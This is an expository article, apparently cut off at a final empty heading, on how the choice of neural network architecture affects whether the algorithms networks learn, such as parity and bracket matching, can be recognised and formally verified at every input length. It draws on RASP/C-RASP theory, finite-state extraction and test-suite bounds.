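# Choosing neural network architectures so that the algorithms they learn can be verified

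## What it takes to recognize and verify a learned algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple arithmetic operations and many adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture fixes the order of the operations and which numbers feed into which. Training sets the weights. In gradient descent, the standard method, a computer measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this thousands of times.

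A trained network sometimes carries out a procedure that nobody wrote down. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained small networks to report whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training strings were short, in one case at most ten symbols, but the networks could still answer correctly at length 10,000. Memorized answers cannot explain this, so the network must be following some rule. The questions are then which rule it follows and whether anyone can prove that rule correct.

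Verifying a learned algorithm matters to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend, because a system can pass every test while following a rule that matches the intended one only on the tested inputs. The two rules may give different results on other inputs, and the tests would not reveal this. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) argued that without formal proof nobody can be certain that a model implements its intended function, and they proposed transforming models into programs that can be formally verified. They also named the usual objections, that networks seem too messy for proofs and that turning what they have learned into code seems too laborious. Researchers who choose an architecture with verification in mind are trying to weaken both objections before training starts. So far this approach has worked mostly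 on small networks and on tasks whose correct algorithm people already knew.

### Three kinds of network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores information about what it has read in a list of numbers called its hidden state. At step t, it computes a new hidden state h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t) from the previous one and the current symbol x_t, then an output y_t = g(h_t). The functions f and g are the same at every step, so the network can process strings of any length.

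A transformer, the architecture used in today's large language models, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel through a stack of layers. Its characteristic operation is attention. For each position, the model scores the positions accessible from it, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. An average ignores order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, numbers that mark each symbol's position.

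A graph neural network works on nodes joined by edges, such as cities joined by roads. In message passing, each node repeatedly updates its numbers from those of its neighbors, and every node uses the same update rule. The network can therefore run on ten nodes or ten thousand with the same weights.

### What tests leave open

Van Rossem and Saxe used the parity task, which is to decide whether a string has an even number of 1s. Its specification, the exact statement of what counts as correct, fits in one line. But if a tester can only feed strings to a trained network and look at the answers, checking every string of length 20 takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 runs and leaves length 21 untested. A network that answered correctly for strings of up to 20 symbols and "even" for all longer ones would pass this check.

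Real learned systems can behave much like this. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes machines that pair a learned controller with a set of clocks, each counting around a short cycle. With cycles of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, five of the six machines trained to reverse or duplicate a string made no error on any sampled input up to length 15,015, although their longest training input had 40 symbols. That length is the product of the five cycles, which is the clocks' range, or the number of distinct combined readings they can give. Across different sets of clocks, 15 machines erred at some sampled length, and their errors began at between 0.5 and 1.1 times the range of their clocks. A tester who stopped at 300 times the training length would have seen no errors from the five machines and could reasonably have concluded that they were correct at every length.

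Perfect behavior also does not reveal the mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks all reached 100% accuracy on one task. The experimenters looked for the smallest group of components in each network that carried the task's key variable. They tested a group by replacing its activity with activity from a different input and checking whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two components, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. These may be different layouts of one algorithm, but a proof written for one layout would not transfer unchanged to another.

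### Parity, with the box open

Now suppose someone knows that the device is a finite-state machine, meaning it has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to the symbol it reads. If it has two states, E and O, and reads two symbols, it has four transitions.

| State | Symbol read | Next state | Number of 1s so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | E | stays even |
| E | 1 | O | becomes odd |
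| O | 0 | O | stays odd |
| O | 1 | E | becomes even |

We want to prove that the machine is in E exactly when it has read an even number of 1s. This is true at the start, because the machine begins in E having read zero 1s, and zero is even. If the claim holds after t symbols, the four rows show that it holds after t + 1. By induction it holds at every length, so we only need to confirm that the machine outputs "even" in E and "odd" in O. A certificate is a finite check like this one that, if it succeeds, proves correctness on all inputs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) also combines finite transition checks with induction, but for much larger controllers extracted from trained networks.

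The argument assumed that we already know which algorithm is being run, which is the hardest part. Verifying a trained network takes three steps. The first is to recognize the algorithm by finding a short, explicit description of it. The second is to prove that the algorithm as described meets the specification, which is the only step the table covers. The third is to prove that the network actually follows the description.

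**Recognizing the algorithm.** The parity network that van Rossem and Saxe examined had 100 hidden units, so its hidden state was a list of 100 numbers rather than a label, E or O. They treated each distinct hidden state as a state of a machine and traced where each input symbol led from it. Partway through training, this machine was a branching tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorization. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to coincide, until every transition led to a state that already existed. The machine was then finite but still had far more than two states. A textbook procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to the machine in the table.

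Recognition is rarely this easy. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for understanding networks completely. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC's researchers believed they more or less understood the 32-weight member, which handles three numbers, but they could not fully explain the 432-weight member, which handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They showed that a few of its 16 hidden units track running maxima of various subsets of the input, but most of the others had dense connections that fitted no simple description. ARC's standard is demanding, because an explanation must make it possible to predict the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, and a proof must meet a standard at least as demanding.

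**Proving the algorithm correct.** Once a learned algorithm is written as ordinary code, people can check it with established software tools. Michaud and colleagues recovered parity from a recurrent network as a program with one variable, which is updated at each step to the exclusive-or of its current value and the incoming bit. For another extracted program, which adds two binary numbers, they wrote a version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, which is connected to the network by its agreement with test data. This gap matters if the network stays in use, but not if the program replaces it, which is one reading of what Michaud and colleagues propose.

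For parity, proving that the network follows the algorithm would mean finding two separate regions in the space of hidden states, one for E and one for O, and showing that the symbol 1 takes every point in the E region into the O region, and likewise for the other three transitions. If merged hidden states are exactly identical, the extracted machine reproduces the network by construction. If they are only very close, the proof also needs a bound on how far the small differences can grow over thousands of steps. A run of 10,000 correct answers is good evidence that they do not grow, but it is not proof. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats a good match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, because a network can match an algorithm that it does not implement.

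Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much computation it takes to verify a learned algorithm. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By inspecting the networks, they found that attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each unit increase in its size, and that the network copies whatever it attends to. They then proved lower bounds on accuracy in several ways. Running a network on all 64^4 inputs takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that uses the network's division into separate paths takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3%. Relying more on the interpretation reduces the computation to 2^21 operations and the guarantee to 70.2%.

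The loss comes from parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Their actual effect is tiny, but a proof must assume the worst way their effects could combine, and that worst case grows quickly as components feed into one another. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) surveyed the area two years later and found that these proof-based methods still operated on small models.

### What the choice of architecture can change

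An architecture can rule out some solutions entirely. A recurrent network confined to two internal states, reading two symbols and giving a yes-or-no answer, can only be one of 128 machines, because there are 16 possible transition tables, two starting states and four ways to label the states. Recognizing the learned algorithm then only requires looking up which of these machines training produced, and this leaves no unexplained behavior to bound.

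An architecture can also rule out the correct algorithm. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of positions in a string of length n at which flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings. Parity has an average sensitivity of n because flipping any bit changes the answer. In a one-layer transformer, each bit contributes one of two fixed amounts to the sums that attention computes, and a decision of fixed complexity based on such sums has average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors. This is too low for parity once strings are long enough. The paper also constructs a four-layer softmax transformer that computes parity at all lengths.

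Training may not find a solution even if one exists. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), a four-layer transformer trained on several tasks generalized well to longer strings on counting and majority voting, with accuracy above 96% on every majority task, but not on a variant of parity. One way to express the difference is the share of all weight settings, within fixed bounds, that solve a task exactly at length n. Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculated this share for one-layer transformers in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*. The share stays constant as n grows when the task is to report the first symbol of a string, but it shrinks like 1/n³ when the task is to look up the symbol at a requested position, so doubling the length reduces it to roughly an eighth.

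They traced the decay to two error terms in the attention scores. Based on this analysis, they changed the model so that one of the terms no longer grows with length. This slowed the decay to 1/n, and average accuracy on strings ten times longer than those in training rose from 60% to 85%. However, a share that shrinks faster does not always mean worse generalization. With one type of positional encoding, the share for majority voting shrank faster than without the encoding, but majority voting generalized equally well.

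Architecture also affects how readable the learned algorithm is. A recurrent network applies the same map at every step, so once two hidden states coincide, they stay identical given the same inputs, and a state diagram is a natural description. A transformer has no such map, and when van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging states in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, they found a pattern in its attention weights but no clear one in its hidden layer. Some designers build in readability from the start. The Transformer Programs method, for example, restricts both the model and its training so that the trained network converts directly into a discrete program.

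### Biases that come from elsewhere

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Besides architecture, Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, list regularization (penalties added during training, such as on large weights), the choice of optimization method, and pretraining on other data as sources of bias. Designers can often produce the same bias in several ways. To make an image classifier give the same answer wherever an object appears, they can build the network from convolutions, which apply one filter across the whole image, or average its predictions over shifted copies of the image, or add shifted copies to the training set. Michaud and colleagues found that one form of regularization, a small penalty on the weights, sometimes made a network's internal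 states easier to decode.

The parity experiments show how much these other sources can matter. Van Rossem and Saxe kept the architecture fixed and varied the amount of training data and the scale of the initial random weights. Every network fitted its training strings. On strings of length 100, accuracy jumped abruptly from 50%, which is guessing, to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. Their approximate theory puts the three influences into one inequality. Two hidden states that call for the same future answers will merge only if

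C < N · G^(n−m).

N is the number of continuations in the training data that follow both strings, and G, which is less than one, is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step. The shorter string has length m, the shortest continuation has length n, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. When m exceeds n, a smaller G makes the right-hand side larger, which is why small initial weights help. A recurrent architecture thus makes the two-state solution possible, but whether training reaches it depends on the data and initialization.

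*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the separation more broadly, with 430 models of four common types, including transformers and a form of recurrent network. In one task, a model had to infer a rule about colored shapes from five labeled examples. When the models started from random weights, their average accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and input format. The researchers then used meta-learning, which tunes the initial weights and the update steps on many related tasks beforehand, and the range narrowed to 82.3–85.8%. Every architecture did badly on tasks far from those used in the tuning.

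Results like these are evidence against crediting the architecture every time a network learns the right algorithm. But they concern what training tends to find, not what a network can represent. The theorem of Kozachinskiy and colleagues covers every setting of the weights, so no initialization, data set or penalty will get a one-layer transformer to compute parity at all lengths.

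## Which algorithms transformers and recurrent networks can learn for every input length

For larger models and tasks other than parity, researchers usually test for length generalization, which is whether a network stays correct on inputs longer than any in its training data. Success is good evidence that the network has learned an algorithm, since memorized answers do not cover longer inputs.

Success is also evidence about inductive bias. When a network trained on short examples generalizes to longer inputs, its architecture and training must have favored the right function, because short examples alone cannot determine what it does with long inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a "no free lunch" theorem about this in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*. Averaged over all functions that agree with the training data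 on short inputs, every learner that fits the data has the same error on longer inputs, and on a yes-or-no task it is wrong half the time. Adding a few longer examples can make a large difference, however. A model trained only on three-digit sums may learn to ignore every digit after the third, but a handful of five-digit sums would force it to process later digits.

Length generalization does not prove that a network has learned a correct algorithm, because errors can begin beyond the longest test, as with the clock-based machines, or go unnoticed at the tested lengths. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add decimal numbers, with a marker before each digit so that the model could match digits in the same place. The models generalized to longer sums of random numbers. But models that wrote the answer in the normal order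 did not generalize at all to sums whose carry runs the whole length, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. The random tests missed this error because a carry rarely travels far in random sums. Passing tests up to some length proves a network correct only if something else limits what the network could be computing, such as a known bound on its number of states.

### Memory and the Chomsky hierarchy

The theory of computation sorts formal languages, which are sets of strings, by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need only a finite-state machine. Context-free languages also need a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. Context-sensitive languages need a tape of length limited by the input, whose cells the machine can read and write in any order. This ordering is part of the Chomsky hierarchy.

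Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether the hierarchy predicts which architectures generalize. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. The architectures included a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and allow it to count), a transformer, and recurrent networks attached to a stack or a tape. Each score below is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best training run. The transformer scores also use the best of five positional encodings.

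| Task | Class | Plain recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs (are the first and last symbols equal?) | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Parity | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
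| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Guessing scores 20% on the sorting task and 50% on the others. The plain recurrent network and its versions with a stack or tape follow the hierarchy fairly closely. The transformer does not, since it sorts well but does little better than guessing on parity, which needs only two states. The LSTM can also sort, because sorting symbols from a small alphabet only requires counting how often each one occurs.

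Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the successful networks. The hidden states of a recurrent network trained on parity formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the last symbol read. This is a finite-state machine with two more states than parity requires. A network with a stack reversed strings as expected, pushing symbols until the input ended and then popping them. The researchers did not claim that the networks were correct at every length, because they had tested only up to a maximum length and had not extracted the machines. On some tasks they counted as solved (a score of at least 90%), accuracy fell slightly as inputs grew, which they attributed to small numerical errors that build up over many steps.

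Theorists have since largely stopped using the Chomsky hierarchy to measure what transformers can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains that the hierarchy suits models that update a state one symbol at a time, as recurrent networks do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the symbols in parallel, so it is more like a Boolean circuit of fixed depth. The usual upper bound on what it can compute is TC0, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits of moderate size built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates.

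But TC0 contains parity, addition and all the other tasks on which trained transformers fail to generalize in these experiments. AC0, the smaller class without majority gates, predicts the results no better. It contains binary addition, which transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs, and excludes majority voting, which they generalize easily. Predicting what transformers learn requires a description closer to the operations they perform.

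### RASP and C-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, provided one with RASP, a small programming language in which every operation acts on a whole sequence at once. It has four main kinds of operation:

- Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do.
- "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition, such as holding the same symbol. It plays the role of attention scores.
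- "Aggregate" gives each position the average of the values at the positions that select marked for it.
- "Selector width" gives each position the number of positions that select marked for it.

On the word "hello", for example, selecting equal letters and taking the selector width gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. One can therefore work out from a program's text how many layers and attention heads are enough to run it.

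C-RASP is a more restricted language built on counting. Yang and Chiang introduced it in 2024, and *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended it with operations on positions. Each line of a program computes one value at every position i, using only the symbol at i and the results of earlier lines.

A line can compute a truth value in these ways:

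- checking whether position i holds a given symbol;
- combining earlier truth values with "not" and "and";
- checking whether one count is at most another;
- in the extended version, checking the remainder when i is divided by a fixed number (a periodic operation).

Or it can compute a count:

- the number of positions up to i at which an earlier line is true, which the extended version can restrict to positions within a fixed distance of i (a local operation);
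- the constant 1, or the sum or difference of two earlier counts;
- one of two earlier counts, chosen by a truth value.

The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

A transformer can easily carry out the central operation. If attention weights every position up to i equally, it returns the average of the zeros and ones at those positions, which is the number of ones divided by the number of positions. Two such averages computed at the same position have the same denominator, so the larger average has the larger count.

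One example is checking whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string. Here is the seven-line C-RASP program for this task, run on the string `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not balanced.

| Line | Position 1: ( | Position 2: ) | Position 3: ) | Position 4: ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
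| 1. Number of ( so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Number of ) so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Violation: line 1 is less than line 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 4. Number of violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Line 4 equals zero | true | true | false | false |
| 6. Line 1 equals line 2 | false | true | false | true |
| 7. Lines 5 and 6 are both true | false | true | false | false |

Lines 1 and 2 count the two kinds of bracket. At position 2, line 7 is true because the string up to that point is balanced. At position 3 there are two closing brackets but only one opening bracket, so line 3 is true. At position 4 the totals are equal again, so line 3 is false, but line 4 still includes the violation at position 3. Line 5 is therefore false at the end, which makes line 7 false even though line 6 is true, and the program rejects the string.

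This program is correct at every length. A string of brackets is balanced exactly when closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. Lines 5 and 6 check these two conditions. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, so that existing software can check such properties automatically.

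### Why parity and the flip-flop language lie outside C-RASP

Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity. They began with programs that have no periodic or local operations, run on strings made of a single repeated symbol, a. On these strings, a line that involves no counting has the same truth value at every position, so the count of positions where it is true either grows by one at each step or stays at zero. Any comparison of sums of these counts at position i has the form c₁·i + c₂ ≥ 0 for constants c₁ and c₂, and its truth value stops changing once i is large enough. Lines that count these results also eventually stop changing in the same way, as do all later lines, including the one that gives the final answer. Beyond some length, the program therefore gives the same answer for even and odd lengths.

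Periodic operations do solve that task, because they can check whether i is even, but they do not solve parity, where the 1s can occur anywhere. To prove this, Huang and colleagues surrounded every a with a long block of b's, chosen so that all the a's fall at the same point in every period and no local operation reaches from one a to the next. The positional operations therefore give no useful information on these padded strings. A program that determined whether the number of a's was even could then be rewritten to do so on a string of a's by counting alone, which is impossible.

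The flip-flop language describes a memory that holds one bit. The symbols a and b each overwrite the stored value, e leaves it unchanged, and a string belongs to the language if the final stored value is b, meaning that its last symbol other than e is b. C-RASP cannot directly express a natural way to check this by counting, which is to look for an earlier b where the number of a's so far equals the number at the current position i, so that no a has come after that b. In a C-RASP count, whether a position is included may depend only on that position and, through local operations, on whether it is close to i.

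Huang and colleagues proved by contradiction that no indirect method works either. They assumed that a flip-flop program exists and added four lines that check for a b whose previous position the program accepts. The extended program would then detect two b's with only e's between them. But an earlier theorem in logic rules out detecting this pattern with a counting language that contains C-RASP without positional operations, and a padding argument extends the result to programs that use them.

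Both languages have tiny finite-state machines, and transformers can represent them. Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed that four layers are enough for parity at all lengths. C-RASP is therefore meant to describe what a transformer is likely to learn in a form that works at every length, not everything it can compute.

### From a conjecture to a guarantee

Zhou and colleagues proposed using a programming language this way with an earlier variant, RASP-L, which limits numbers to small integers and allows only simple operations on positions, such as comparing two positions or moving to the next one. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths, a short RASP-L program can solve it, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

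Models generalized to longer inputs on all four tested tasks that have short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Those trained to count over sequences of up to 60 numbers, for example, were nearly perfect at 150, the longest length tested. The three tasks without a known short program were addition, parity, and copying strings made of only two symbols. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than the training length.

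The two copying tasks show why a small change to a task can matter. If every symbol is different, the model can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and copy the symbol that followed it. When symbols repeat, there are many earlier occurrences, so the model has to keep track of exact positions.

The researchers also rewrote addition so that it had a shorter program, which makes these results stronger evidence than if they had only sorted known successes from known failures. Writing the digits of a sum from right to left makes each carry easy to work out from the digit just written. With this format and the digit markers, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits were perfect at 50 digits, even when the carry ran the whole length.

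The conjecture predicts only behavior. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights resemble those of the RASP-L program, so verification still requires showing that the network follows the program, for instance by decompiling the transformer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the solution by chance, but a large one with random initial weights is more likely to mix many computations together chaotically.

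RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program. Huang and colleagues addressed this with C-RASP and an idealized learner. For each n, the learner starts with the transformers that accept up to n symbols, have finite-precision weights, and use positions only through the distances between them. From those that give the right output on every input of length up to n/2, it selects one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

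The score increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty, summed over all distances, for attention that depends on position alone. The penalty discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to have appeared together in training.

If a C-RASP program exists for a task, the theorem guarantees that there is some length N₀ beyond which the learner always succeeds. For every n above N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n, although the learner saw only inputs half as long. The proof works by elimination:

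1. The C-RASP program provides a solution whose complexity score stays below a fixed bound for every n, so the learner's choices have bounded scores too.
2. Infinitely many transformers have scores below the bound, but they carry out only finitely many different algorithms.
3. Each wrong algorithm makes an error at some finite length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs reach that length.
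4. After the learner has rejected the last wrong algorithm, every remaining choice is correct.

Nobody has a practical bound on N₀, so the theorem cannot certify any particular trained network. It also assumes a learner that fits every short input perfectly, whereas real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs. The theorem is best read as describing which tasks suit the architecture.

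The framework also explains why transformers fail at some tasks. In a transformer that meets the theorem's conditions, the second half of an input of length 2N can use only about C·log N bits of information from the first half, where C does not depend on N. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N bits, so such a transformer cannot do it for every N. It cannot do addition for every input length either, because adding zero to a number copies it. On these tasks, the score of any solution that keeps working must grow without limit as inputs get longer.

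Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them at lengths of 101 to 150. They counted an answer as correct only if every output symbol was right. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. Results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the prediction, with failures on parity, addition and copying with repeats.

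The agreement is strong, but most of the tasks came from earlier studies, so the theory was partly explaining known results. An ordinary training run could also do worse, because the researchers chose model sizes and learning rates by their accuracy at lengths 51 to 100, and for most tasks they averaged only runs that were perfect at the training lengths.

### What changes the set of learnable algorithms

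**Positional encodings.** For transformers without positional encodings, the theory predicts success only on tasks whose C-RASP programs need no periodic or local operations. These tasks include majority voting and balanced brackets. Checking whether a string of a's has even length requires a periodic operation, and copying a string of distinct symbols requires a local one. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, transformers could copy such strings at lengths beyond those in training when they used learned absolute encodings, which assign a vector to each position, but not when they had no encoding. Each training input started at a random position so that the vectors for later positions were also trained.

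Chen and colleagues analyzed a simplified form of attention and found that absolute and relative encodings lead gradient descent to different solutions. Relative encodings, which depend on distance, have more potential to extend to larger inputs. But in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) still expect two distance-based methods common in language models, rotary encodings and ALiBi, to stay within C-RASP's limits.

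A recurrent network can update a stored state at every symbol, so it has no special difficulty with parity or the flip-flop language. Earlier researchers had found that LSTMs performed well on all the regular languages that Huang and colleagues used.

A transformer can gain some of this ability by applying the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a method that varies the number of repetitions with the difficulty of the problem. The method suits tasks that a RASP-L program can solve when run repeatedly, including parity, addition and copying. It generalized to longer inputs better than the baselines.

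**State-space models.** These are recurrent networks whose state update is linear, which makes them easier to train in parallel. In a diagonal model, each number h in the hidden state has its own update,

h_t = λ(x_t) · h_{t−1} + μ(x_t),

where the current symbol x_t determines λ and μ. One such number is enough for the flip-flop language. On the symbol b, the model sets λ = 0 and μ = 1, which stores a 1. On a, it sets both to 0, which stores a 0. On e, it sets λ = 1 and μ = 0, which leaves the stored value alone.

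As a string of 1s grows, its parity alternates between odd and even, but h cannot alternate forever if λ lies between 0 and 1, as in many designs. Because λ and μ are constant on such a string, h either settles toward a fixed value or keeps moving in one direction. Adding layers does not help if the arithmetic has fixed precision, because a layer whose inputs settle also settles. Allowing λ = −1 solves the problem, since h can then start at 1 and change sign whenever the model reads a 1.

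Even with negative values, a diagonal model is less capable than a general recurrent network. A general recurrent network can track the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements by storing which of the 120 possible orders is current and updating it at each step. In a diagonal model, the λ values multiply to the same product in any order, but the result of the rearrangements depends on the sequence in which they are applied. Stacking a fixed number of diagonal layers still keeps the model within TC0, and complexity theorists believe that this task lies outside that class.

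A transformer that writes out its working can store information in the text it has produced. Zhou and colleagues had transformers write the running parity after the marker for each 1. Most models trained on inputs longer than 35 symbols then had perfect accuracy on inputs of 50 symbols. But on the task of finding the most frequent symbol, writing steps in a format that seems natural to people lowered accuracy, because producing the steps required a more complicated program than producing the answer directly.

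Earlier theorists had proved that a transformer with enough written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. Kraus and colleagues showed that transformers lose most of this power if every step must also be learnable in a way that extends to longer inputs. If the alphabet is fixed and a C-RASP program can produce each next symbol, the whole procedure can solve only problems in TC0.

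Simulating a Turing machine requires copying arbitrary strings, which C-RASP cannot do, and finding the latest value written to a memory cell, which is the flip-flop problem again. The proposed solution gives each memory cell its own label, called a signpost token, and records changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and holds either 0 or 1. If the text contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell must now hold 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the most recent entry. With these two devices, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine in a way that the idealized learner can extend to longer inputs. The length of the text grows in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

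For parity, the method needs no signposts. The model writes "even", "odd", "even" and so on until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. For the input 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". At each step, the model only has to count the 1s in the input, count the words it has written, and look at the previous word.

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on inputs of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. With this format, the models generalized well to twice the training length on parity, while a more obvious way of writing the steps failed. On the rearrangement task, signposts alone extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. These figures come from the three best runs for each task and format, which the researchers selected partly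 by accuracy on longer inputs.

The guarantee for general computation also assumes that the number of available signposts grows with the input. A real model can process only a limited amount of text, so a fixed number is enough in practice, but the model is then no longer guaranteed to be correct at every length.

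## When passing tests up to some length proves correctness at every length

Huang and colleagues' guarantee for C-RASP tasks gives no way to calculate the training length it needs. If such a length were known, a finite set of tests could prove a network correct on inputs of every length.

A length generalization bound for a class of models is a function N such that if two models of size at most c give the same answers on all inputs of length up to N(c), they give the same answers on all inputs. Size can mean the number of states, the length of a program or the largest constant in it. To verify a trained network this way, a tester needs a correct reference model from the same class, proof that the network belongs to the class, and an upper limit on the network's size. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) explains that without some such restriction, no set of tests is complete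 in general.

### Finite-state machines

If two finite-state machines with m and n states differ on some string, they differ on one of length at most m + n − 2. Suppose a network's architecture limits it to three states, and we want to check whether it computes parity, which a two-state machine can do. We only need to test the binary strings of length up to 2 + 3 − 2 = 3. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 of these, counting the empty string, and a network that answers all of them correctly computes parity at every length.

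Testing strings only up to length 2 would not be enough. Suppose a machine counts 1s but stops at two, with states "zero", "one" and "many". It outputs "odd" in state "one" and "even" in the other two. It is right on 14 of the 15 strings up to length 3 and wrong only on 111. The table combines its states with the parity machine's states, E and O, and groups those that strings of each length do not distinguish.

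| Strings tried | States that still behave alike |
|---|---|
| Length 0 | {E, zero, many}, {O, one} |
| Up to length 1 | {E, zero}, {many}, {O, one} |
| Up to length 2 | {E, zero}, {many}, {O}, {one} |
| Up to length 3 | {E}, {zero}, {many}, {O}, {one} |

At length 0, states can be separated only by their own outputs. At length 1, many separates from E and zero, because a 1 takes E and zero to states with output "odd" but takes many back to itself. O and one separate at length 2, because a 1 takes them to E and many, which separated at length 1. The two starting states, E and zero, separate at length 3, because a 1 takes them to O and one.

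Bordais and Neider (2025) prove the general result in the same way in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*. The outputs first divide the m + n states into two groups. Each time the maximum string length increases by one, at least one group must split; if none does, no longer string will split them either. Since there can be at most m + n groups, the splitting ends by length m + n − 2, and starting states that are still in the same group give the same outputs on every string. A cruder argument, which follows both machines through their mn possible pairs of states, gives a weaker bound of mn − 1, as Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words*. In the example, that bound would require testing 63 strings instead of 15.

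A tester often needs far fewer strings. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed for machines with no more states than the reference. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the reference. Five strings are enough to check that a network with at most two states computes parity. The empty string and 1 must give different answers, so they lead to the network's two states. The strings 0, 10 and 11 then show where the other three transitions lead.

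The saving disappears if the network may have many more states than the reference. According to *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), the number of tests in existing methods grows exponentially with the number of extra states, and a tester who cannot see inside a machine usually has no sensible small limit on extra states. An ordinary recurrent network with 100 hidden units, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^3200 possible hidden states. A designer who chooses an architecture with three states knows the limit before testing starts.

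### When a bound can be computed

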